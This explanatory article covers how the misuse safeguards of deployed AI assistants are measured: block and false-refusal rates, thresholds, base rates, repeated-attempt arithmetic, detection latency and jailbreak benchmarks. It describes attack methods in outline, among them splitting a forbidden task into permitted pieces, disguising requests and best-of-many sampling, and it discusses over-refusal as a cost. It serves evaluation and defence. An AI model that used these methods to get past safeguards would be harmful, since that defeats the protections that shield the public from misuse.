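# Measuring how well deployed AI assistants resist harmful requests: block rates, false refusals, consistency and detection time

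## What is measured when an assistant is tested against misuse

AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT answer requests from the general public, and a small share of users want help with something harmful, such as writing malware or running a fraud. Developers train their assistants to decline these requests. They also run filters around the assistant, review its logs and close the accounts of people who abuse it. Together, these measures are the assistant's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the assistant to give help that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

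Testers measure how often safeguards stop harmful requests, how often they stop legitimate ones by mistake, whether the decision holds when somebody repeats or rewords a request, and how fast the developer finds and blocks a new jailbreak. The numbers are easy to misread, mostly because two testers who both report a "refusal rate" may have counted different things at different points in the same system.

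### The path of one request

When a user asks Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic released to the public in September 2026, to look for security flaws in a compiled program, a classifier first checks the request. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores a request or an answer and blocks it if the score is above a set threshold. Fable models run these checks on every request, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that they cover everything the model reads. A file, a search result or a stored memory can trigger a block, so users are sometimes blocked because of text they never typed.

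For cybersecurity, the check has two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Traffic that looks cyber-related then goes to a trained language-model classifier, and the probe and classifier results together determine whether to block it. The first stage uses little compute and can tolerate more false alarms, because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a two-stage system of this kind in which about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, though they had set that stage's threshold to flag only 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats.

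The model may still refuse a request that the classifiers let through, because it has been trained to decline some requests. Anthropic treats classifier blocks and the model's own refusals as distinct events, but the customer's software receives both under the label "refusal". Anyone counting from logs can tell them apart only by a further field, which names the classifier responsible for a block.

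If the model does start to answer, a classifier can check the answer as it is generated. Cunningham and colleagues favour the exchange classifier, which scores the answer in batches together with the request, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. It can stop a reply partway through.

A user whose request is blocked may still get an answer. Under fallback, the system sends the flagged request to a less capable model, which is Claude Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. The user sees a notice and the name of the model that answered. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. Other designs handle flags according to the classifier's confidence. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier, returns a policy category and a confidence score with each verdict, so an operator can block a high-confidence cyber-abuse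 flag and send a low-confidence one to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude writes a short assessment of the conversation immediately after each response, including a priority score for human review. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method caught 78% of the Claude Fable 5 conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possible misuse, and 94% of those marked as high priority. Because the comparison is with another classifier, these rates measure agreement between two automated systems and don't account for misuse that both miss.

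Reviewers' findings can lead to action against an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, using the lessons to strengthen its safeguards. Suspicion of a user can also change later answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports a more conservative refusal boundary for users flagged as potentially high risk, so the same words can get an answer on one account and a refusal on another.

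### Why testers measure the deployed system

Testing the bare model leaves out most of these layers, and the difference is large. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic sent harmful single prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas to the model alone, through the programming interface (API), and to the model on claude.ai, which adds a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model). The harmless response rate, the share of prompts where the reply did not help with the harm, was 94.67% on the bare API and 99.53% on claude.ai, or about 53 failures per 1,000 prompts compared with about 5.

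The ranking of models changed as well. Fable 5.1 did worst of the five Claude models on the bare API but nearly tied for first on claude.ai, where Claude Opus 5 came last. The added caution also raised refusals of benign prompts on sensitive subjects from 0% to 0.34%.

Even the claude.ai figures don't measure the full system, because Anthropic tested both set-ups without the real-time probes and later monitoring that it uses in production. In cybersecurity, those extra layers determine nearly all of the difference in how much help a user gets. The underlying model built working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against a stripped-down test version of part of the Firefox browser with safeguards off. When safeguards were on, the classifiers fired consistently across the company's cyber capability tests and sent the work to Opus 4.8, so a member of the public gets roughly the help that Opus 4.8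 would give.

Bare-model tests show what an attacker would gain if every outer layer failed, and what vetted customers get from Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model offered to them by Anthropic with looser safeguards. These tests are a poor guide to what happens when an ordinary user types a harmful request.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A request is either harmful or legitimate, and the system either stops it (by refusing, filtering or rerouting) or answers it. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 requests through the full system, 200 of them harmful, with these invented results:

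| | Stopped | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 196 | 804 | 1,000 |

The block rate is the share of harmful requests that the system stops. In a test with 200 harmful and 800 legitimate requests, a system that stops 180 of the harmful ones has a block rate of 90%. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system stops. If it stops 16 of the 800, that rate is 2%. Precision is the share of stopped requests that were harmful, in this case 180 of 196, or about 92%. Precision depends on the system and on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful. In live use the base rate is far below the test's one in five, so precision is much lower.

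A block rate is nearly useless on its own, because an assistant that refused everything would score 100%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, notes that in red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its failures, a model that avoids every sensitive topic looks robust unless the test also includes benign requests.

The false refusal rate also differs from a classifier's false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the classifier flags. In the cascade that sent 10% of traffic to a second stage, most first-stage flags never became refusals. Reports from live services often give a third figure, the share of all traffic that the classifiers flag. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 0.05% for their final system, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the figure is only an upper bound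 on the share of traffic flagged by mistake.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, that end in an answer graded harmful. It can be lower than one minus the block rate, which is 10% in the example, because some answered requests get no usable help. If the grader, the person or model that judges the answers, finds that only 12 of the 20 answered requests got usable help and the other eight got something vague or wrong, the attack success rate is 6%. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if it meets at least half as many points on a checklist as the answer of a model without safeguards. Jailbreaks can themselves make answers worse. When the same researchers put difficult science questions to Claude Opus 4 in two disguised forms of the kind attackers use, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

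A rerouted request counts as blocked, but the fallback model still answers it, and the attack succeeds if that answer is harmful.

Refusals can also be left out of the score. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well models screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the benign ones. Its true-positive rate (the share of hazardous sequences caught) differs by an order of magnitude depending on whether refusals are excluded or counted as hazard warnings. Excluding them loses information, because the model refused toxins more than twice as often as benign sequences, but counting them as warnings credits the model with screening it may not have done.

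### Rates of what, among whom

Each of these rates needs a unit, such as requests or sessions. At the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. A system with a session rate just under 5% could be flagging only 0.1% of requests. If each request has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a session of 50 requests has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of containing at least one flag.

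Real flags are not independent, and fallback distorts the count further. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells software developers that after a conversation on the API has fallen back, later turns can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns carry no refusal marker because no model declined them, so the log might show one block when the user got 20 replies from the weaker model. In the Claude apps, one request can instead be counted more than once, because it stays in the conversation and may trigger the same safeguard again if the user switches back to Fable.

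Assistants usually score lower when results are counted by conversation rather than by prompt. In the Fable 5.1 system card's child-safety tests on the bare API, 99.90% of replies to single harmful prompts were harmless, but the model behaved appropriately throughout 84% of the longer conversations. The gap is partly because the longer conversations use a simulated user who pushes towards harm, and partly because one bad reply fails the whole conversation.

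Some misuse can't be seen in any single request. The security company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 for Anthropic. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. A count of forbidden requests that got past the safeguards would be zero for these sessions, even though the attackers reached their goal four times with the second model's help. Detecting such misuse means looking across requests and accounts, which requires logs. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for companies whose contracts bar Anthropic from retaining their data. It looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

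A rate should also be reported with the kind of requests it was measured on. The same assistant, tested at the same time, will have different block rates for prompts that experts wrote to be harmful, attacks by paid testers, and production traffic (the requests that real users send to the live service). Reports of relative changes should likewise state what they count. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. That figure includes justified fallbacks, so the false refusal rate may not have fallen by the same proportion.

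Dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, have no agreed label. For example, producing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and professional security testers break into systems with permission. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It intends to block the first two on Fable 5, and it also blocks a large fraction of the third as a "safety margin". A security tester with a signed contract would count a block on high-risk dual use as a false refusal, while Anthropic would count it as correct.

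The measured rates depend heavily on how requests are labeled. Suppose 50 of the 200 harmful requests in the table were dual-use, and the system blocked 45 of them. If those 50 are relabeled as legitimate, the block rate stays at 90% (135 of 150), but the false refusal rate rises from 2% to about 7% (61 of 850), even though the system's decisions are the same. A false refusal rate therefore means little without the policy that defines a legitimate request. If a developer revises that policy, comparing new figures with earlier ones requires using the same labels for both.

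### Consistency, and two things called latency

Consistency is how far the system's decision stays the same when someone repeats a request or rewords it without changing its meaning. An average block rate does not measure this. One system might always stop the same 90 of 100 harmful requests and never stop the other ten, while another might stop each of the 100 nine times out of ten. Both have a block rate of 90%, but an attacker can get the second system to answer any of the 100 by trying repeatedly. A system that answers everything is also perfectly consistent, so the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter combines consistency with correctness. It counts a model as robust on a test item only if the model responds correctly to every permitted variation that keeps the meaning.

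The remaining measures concern how quickly the developer responds to a new attack. Detection latency is the time from the first use of the attack to when the developer notices it. Closure time is the time from then until a tested fix is in service. If someone first uses a jailbreak on 1 March, the developer notices it on 11 March and the fix goes live on 14 March, detection latency is ten days, closure time is three days, and the attack was usable for thirteen days. The date of first use is the hardest to establish because developers usually have to reconstruct it from logs. If the earliest uses left no trace, the reported latency is too short.

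Tests of automated monitors also need to check for false alarms, because a monitor that raises alarms constantly will detect every change promptly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) measures latency as the delay between a change in incoming traffic and the monitor's alarm, and pairs each test with a stream in which nothing changes. The monitors caught 91.5% of the changes, but only 86.8% of the tests counted as valid detections when the monitor also had to raise no alarm on the unchanged stream.

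Engineers also use the word "latency" for the time that a filter adds to each reply, often a fraction of a second. This delay is separate from how long an attack goes unnoticed. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a classifier that reasons through a written policy, and lists the time and computing power it can need among the classifier's limitations. Falling back to a second model also adds a delay. When Anthropic's API streams a reply and the first model declines before producing any text, the user waits for the declined attempt before the second model's answer begins.

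## How block rate, false refusals and delay are linked arithmetically

When a developer lowers a classifier's threshold, the classifier blocks more harmful requests and also more legitimate ones. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. The threshold in use, called the operating point, sets both the block rate and the false-positive rate.

### From a score to a decision

Developers often start from the false-positive rate they are willing to accept, written α. They run the classifier on a sample of legitimate requests, sort the scores, and put the threshold where only a share α of the scores lie above it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the threshold τ as the (1 − α) quantile of those scores:

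τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C})

s(x) is the score of request x, and C is the sample of legitimate requests. If C contains 1,000 requests and α = 1%, ten of them score above τ. The deployed classifier blocks any request with s(x) > τ.

This calculation uses no harmful requests. The developer chooses the false-positive rate, and the block rate is then whatever share of harmful requests scores above τ.

A smaller α requires a larger sample. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, so a sample of 1,000 is too small to locate the threshold. Even at α = 5%, Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that with a sample of 200 prompts, chance alone could raise the false-positive rate to about 9%. The target rate also holds only for traffic that resembles the sample, and real traffic often doesn't.

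Some filters produce no score. A language model acting as a judge may return only "block" or "pass", as in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026). The developer then changes the balance between block rate and false refusals by rewriting the judge's instructions, and each version has its own pair of error rates. The paper defines risk as the share of malicious requests that pass (one minus the block rate) and utility as the share of benign requests that pass (one minus the false-positive rate).

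### The ROC curve and what its area hides

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the block rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It runs from the corner where the classifier blocks nothing to the corner where it blocks everything. The curve of a classifier that guesses at random follows the diagonal between these corners, while the curve of a good classifier rises steeply at the left edge. The table gives four points on the curve of a hypothetical classifier.

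| Threshold | Block rate | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99% | 3% | 0.960 |
| 0.50 | 95% | 0.5% | 0.945 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.05% | 0.800 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.005% | 0.500 |

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. An area of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The area is a poor guide to how a filter will perform, because it averages over false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and no developer would run a filter that blocks a third of legitimate requests.

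Suppose every jailbreak of one kind scores higher than 93% of legitimate requests and lower than the other 7%. The area under the ROC curve is 0.93, but at a false-positive rate of 5% the classifier catches none of these jailbreaks. Tehabsim and colleagues measured a similar case. A detector with an area of 0.942 for one family of attacks caught 11.4% of those attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. They recommend reporting the detection rate for each family of attacks at a stated, low false-positive rate.

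Youden's J is another summary. *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (Youden, 1950) proposed it as an objective way to compare medical tests that imperfectly separate sick people from healthy ones. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which for a filter is the block rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that blocks harmful and legitimate requests equally often. The threshold with the largest J is where the ROC curve is highest above the diagonal (Weisstein, *Youden's J Statistic*). Of the four thresholds in the table, 0.20 has the largest J, and it blocks 3% of legitimate requests. Whether 0.20 is a sensible choice depends on what share of requests are harmful.

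### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter runs at the threshold of 0.50. The filter stops 95 of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the 999,900 legitimate ones, or about 5,000. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 5,095 requests it stops are harmful.

In general, if π is the base rate, b the block rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

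πb / (πb + (1 − π)f)

A better classifier that kept the block rate at 95% and cut the false-positive rate to 0.05% would stop about 500 legitimate requests a day, and about 16% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, which is close to the base rate. Raising the block rate would barely increase the share of correct flags. If a filter caught all 100 harmful requests but still stopped 5,000 legitimate ones, under 2% of its flags would be correct.

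*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the same arithmetic to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, about 58% are real. But if there are a hundred false alarms a day and two real ones, only about 2% are real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system, and he expected security officers to start ignoring alarms if they kept proving false.

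An assistant's filter differs from Axelsson's network in that it blocks automatically, so wrong flags affect users. His worry about tired staff applies directly where human reviewers check the flags or a developer closes accounts because of them.

Because harmful requests are rare, a filter also looks better than it is when judged by how many of the requests it lets through are harmless. In the example, that proportion is 99.9995%, but it would be 99.99% with no filter.

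A second check helps because nearly 2% of the 5,095 flagged requests are harmful, compared with 0.01% of all traffic. If a second classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would confirm about 90 of the harmful requests and 25 of the legitimate ones, so 78% of the final blocks would be right. The overall block rate would fall to about 90%. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same requests, so the gain is smaller in practice. Waiting for further evidence about the same user works on a similar principle. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for security teams, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

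### Choosing a threshold by cost

A filter that is wrong 98% of the time may still be worth running, if a missed attack does far more damage than a false refusal. Let m be the cost of answering a harmful request and c the cost of stopping a legitimate one. The average cost per request is

π(1 − b)m + (1 − π)fc

and the best threshold is the one that makes this sum smallest. With the invented classifier and 100 harmful requests in a million, moving from a threshold of 0.50 to 0.80 lets 15 more harmful requests through each day and spares about 4,500 legitimate ones. The move is worth making if one missed attack is less bad than 300 false refusals. Going the other way, from 0.50 to 0.20, stops four more harmful requests and about 25,000 more legitimate ones. That pays only if a missed attack is worse than 6,250 false refusals.

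The same rule applies to a single request. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities of harm, blocking does less expected harm than answering whenever the score exceeds c / (c + m). Someone who thinks a missed attack is 300 times as bad as a false refusal should therefore block any request with more than about a 0.33% chance of being harmful, even though a request just above that threshold is almost certainly innocent.

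Youden's J has a built-in cost ratio. Maximising J gives the lowest cost only when m / c equals (1 − π) / π. With one harmful request in 10,000, that ratio is 9,999, which is why maximising J selects the threshold that refuses 30,000 legitimate requests a day. In a test set where one request in five is harmful, the implied ratio is only 4, yet maximising J would select the same threshold. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, raised this objection for medical tests and doubted that the built-in ratio matches the decision-maker's priorities.

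Reasonable people will put different values on m and c. A biologist who loses an afternoon's work to a blocked question will set c high, while an official who worries about pandemics will set m so high that almost any number of refusals is acceptable. They could agree on every measured rate and still want different thresholds. The value of m also varies by subject, so a developer has reason to run a stricter filter for biological weapons than for pirated films.

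Falling back to a weaker model also changes the calculation. The user still gets an answer, so c is lower than for an outright refusal and the best threshold moves down. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the two models, takes roughly this view of safeguards that fired on about 5% of ordinary queries. The reviewer called them overeager and wanted the rate cut to 1% and then 0.1%, but understood why Anthropic prioritized avoiding misses and reasoned that the realistic alternative was using the weaker model all the time.

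Nobody can measure m precisely, especially for disasters that have never happened, but the calculation can be run in reverse to infer m from a developer's choice of threshold. If a developer knows the curve and the base rate and chooses 0.50 from the four thresholds in the table, the choice implies that a missed attack is as bad as somewhere between 300 and 6,250 false refusals. Other people can then dispute that range.

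### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

Everything so far treats each request as a single event, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 1% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 63%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that the chance rises to about 98% with 400 attempts. To limit an attacker with 100 attempts to a 5% chance of success, a developer would need to reduce p to about 0.05%.

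The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts rarely are. The simplest example is a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text. Sending it an identical request 100 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once.

Harmful requests also differ in how easily they succeed, so applying the formula to an average success rate overstates the attacker's chance of success. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the formula holds for each prompt separately, but the average success rate rises more slowly because a few prompts very rarely succeed. Extra attempts on an easy prompt add little, since the attacker has mostly succeeded already.

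Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, illustrate how large the error can be. They concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the assistant reads, but the arithmetic is the same. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios, with the extra safeguards off, and 0.56% succeeded. If attempts were independent and scenarios equally vulnerable, it should have broken into about 27 scenarios, but it broke into only 13. In a second test, where the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% of attempts succeeded across 14 scenarios. The formula gives about nine broken scenarios, but all the successes were in one.

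Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each refusal may do better on the next attempt. If the chance of success rises steadily from 1% on the first attempt to 6% on the hundredth, the chance of at least one success is about 97%, compared with 63% for an attacker whose chance stays at 1% per attempt. A tester who measures only first attempts would miss this difference.

Account controls lower an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding, because repeated attempts also give the developer more chances to notice. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 2% chance of getting the account closed. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding from that account cannot exceed about 34%, however many attempts they plan. Their overall chance rises again if they can easily open new accounts.

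Grader errors also add up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical grader that wrongly marks 1% of failed answers as successes. If a tester makes 50 attempts at each harmful goal and counts a goal as reached when any attempt passes, the tester would count about 39.5% of goals as reached even if no attempt had worked. A grader accurate enough for single answers may therefore be useless for a test with many attempts.

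### What zero successes prove

When testers report that no attack succeeded, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts. If the true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate, which is close to 3/n when n is large. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1%.

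If the true success rate per attempt is 1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no successes in 300 trials can't rule out that rate, and a single success in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success, and lowering the bound by each further factor of ten takes ten times as many trials.

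Related trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in a web browser with its strongest safeguards on, making ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.23%. If the ten attempts in each scenario always have the same outcome, there are effectively only 129 trials, and the bound is about 2.3%. The appropriate bound is probably between the two.

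The bound also covers only attackers like those who took part, and more trials by the same people would not change that. Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection. If the attempts were independent, the formula puts the success rate for such attackers below 0.05%, but he warned that the result guaranteed nothing against somebody with a more sophisticated approach.

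### Adding time

Once somebody finds a jailbreak that works, the damage depends on how long it stays usable. A rough estimate is

harmful answers ≈ attempts per day × success rate × (detection latency + closure time)

Suppose attackers use a new jailbreak 50 times a day and it works 80% of the time. If the developer takes ten days to notice it and three more to put a fix in service, the attackers get about 520 harmful answers. If the developer takes two days in total, the attackers get about 80.

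False positives lengthen this delay, because reviewers have to find the new attack among the false alarms. Suppose a separate monitor sends suspicious conversations to human reviewers. It checks 1,000,000 requests a day with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and it flags one use of the new jailbreak each day. The reviewers have time to read a random 500 of the roughly 5,000 daily flags, so they have a one in ten chance each day of reading the jailbreak flag and will need ten days on average to find one. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, they could read practically all the flags and would probably find the jailbreak on the first day. If the fix still takes three days, the number of harmful answers falls from 520 to 160, even though the filter that blocks requests hasn't changed.

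The estimate assumes that use of the jailbreak stays constant, but a jailbreak posted online will probably spread. If attempts start at 50 a day and grow by 20% daily, a thirteen-day delay produces about 1,940 harmful answers and a two-day delay produces 88. Delay then adds many more harmful answers than the simple formula predicts, because most of the misuse happens near the end. Harmful answers also continue after an incomplete fix. If the fix cuts the success rate to 10% and attackers keep making 50 attempts a day, they get another 500 harmful answers over the next hundred days.

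Counting answers makes most sense for harms that add up, such as fraudulent messages. If a single answer is enough to do the damage, a two-day response comes too late, because 50 attempts at an 80% block rate are practically certain to produce a success on the first day. But many serious projects need more than one answer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a misuse attempt as one in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Closing a jailbreak within days could interrupt such an attempt before it is finished.

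Clymer and colleagues also build response time into the decision to release a model. Their hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks, and allows itself a month to notice and correct a rise in risk. It must therefore show that the risk will stay below its limit for the coming month, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. The month is arbitrary, and each developer would replace it with a cautious estimate of its own response time. A slower developer has to forecast further ahead and keep today's risk further below the limit, to leave room for any rise before it can act.

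## Tests with fixed sets of harmful requests

A tester can compare several assistants by writing one list of harmful requests and sending it to all of them. Such a test is cheap, and other people can repeat it. But the score also depends on other choices, so two teams using the same list can report very different percentages for the same system.

### How a fixed test is built

The tester chooses a set of harmful goals, such as getting a phishing email that imitates a bank. The tester sends each goal to the system either as a plain request or inside an attack wrapper, which rewords or disguises the request to get it past the safeguards. The tester decides how many times to try each goal, picks a grader to judge the answers, and combines the verdicts into one score.

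Researchers use "attack success rate" for both the share of answers that are harmful and the share of goals that produce at least one harmful answer, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a test has 100 goals and tries each one five times with each of three wrappers, which produces 1,500 answers. If the grader marks 30 of them as harmful, the success rate per answer is 2%. If those 30 answers cover 20 different goals, the success rate per goal is 20%. Adding a fourth wrapper that never works would cut the rate per answer to 1.5% and leave the rate per goal at 20%.

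Three benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for later tests, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how each one scores an answer. HarmBench, a framework for comparing automated attacks, uses specialised classifiers to mark each answer as a success or a failure. JailbreakBench has a fixed set of harmful behaviours and uses a language model to mark answers safe or unsafe. StrongREJECT argues that pass-or-fail grading can overstate an attack's success, because an answer may avoid refusing and still contain little that would help anyone do harm.

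StrongREJECT therefore scores how useful the answer is. The grader records whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues give the combined score as

(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that gets the lowest rating on both scales. An answer that is completely convincing but not at all specific scores 0.5.

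The most widely used benchmarks publish their prompts and graders so that others can check the results. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can then train on the prompts or tune their systems to the grader, which raises the score without making the system harder to attack.

### The gap between plain and disguised requests

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks for the AI industry, keeps its attacks secret partly for that reason. Its jailbreak benchmark sends a system each harmful request in plain form and then in disguised forms. The main result is the Resilience Gap, the share of plain requests answered safely minus the share of disguised ones answered safely. If a system answers 95% of plain requests safely and 80% of disguised ones, the gap is 15 points. The same grader judges both sets of answers, so the difference should come from the attacks.

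MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack. All 39 scored lower under attack than on plain requests. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists the results without naming the systems, so buyers could not use them to choose between products.

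Maple and colleagues published version 1.0 in October 2026. It uses 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and reported results for eleven attacks, after dropping a twelfth because of a problem with the grader. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Version 0.5 used different models, attacks and grading standards, so comparing the two versions' results doesn't show whether models became more resistant.

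The gap, which averaged 7.57 points, also differed by model size. The three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the average for the five larger models was close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without an attack. Maple and colleagues suggest several reasons: the models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, the grader may have made mistakes, or the models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. A developer could cause the last of these deliberately by training a model to refuse anything written in the style of a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. This would shrink the model's gap but increase its false refusals.

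An unsafe system can also have a small gap. One that gives unsafe answers to 60% of plain requests and 62% of disguised ones has a gap of only two points, so anyone using the benchmark needs the baseline rate as well as the gap.

### When two success rates can be compared

Most comparisons in research papers don't have even this much in common. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them about which system is safer or which attack is stronger.

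Chouldechova and colleagues treat each published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to say what counts as a successful attack, which population of harmful goals the test represents, and what the attacker is allowed to do. A comparison of two rates is meaningful only if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate accurately measures its own probability, which they call measurement validity. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. Adding more patients would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

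Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on the open model Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival attack. Their attack varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. For each request, it collected 392 answers (eight under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model selected the most promising one for grading. The rival attack collected one answer per request. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, 392 tries will produce at least one success about 98% of the time. The two rates can't show which attack is more effective, because one is based on the best of 392 answers and the other on a single answer.

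Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings themselves made the model easier to attack. They sent 100 requests to Llama 2 models and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness). The best-of-49 rate, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries, rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on a given try, but gave a small chance to others that had practically none before. A request with a 5% chance on each try has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries. Most of the effect that Huang and colleagues had credited to the settings came from combining them with many tries.

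In the third case, a survey by Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models. They tried each attack about 50 times per request, but tried their baseline, the plain request with no attack, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues tried the plain requests 50 times each on Llama 2 7B and got a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The graders differed, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but a new attack should clearly have to beat repeating the plain request.

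The 83% probably overstates the effect of repetition, because it came from a temperature of 2.0, twice the highest setting in Huang's study. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at 0.8, the default in a common program for running open models, with 100 answers to each of 50 plain requests. Every request produced at least one answer without a standard refusal phrase, but a stricter grader counted success on only 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by hand found success on about 42%. Some of the other answers were incoherent text containing words from the request.

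Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the number of tries. On the open model Vicuna, an attack based on fictional scenarios succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 answers. When they allowed both attacks at most five answers, the fictional attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The second comparison is fairer but still not quite even, because the rewriting attack was also cut from five starting points to one.

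#### Requests that are not harmful, and graders that err unevenly

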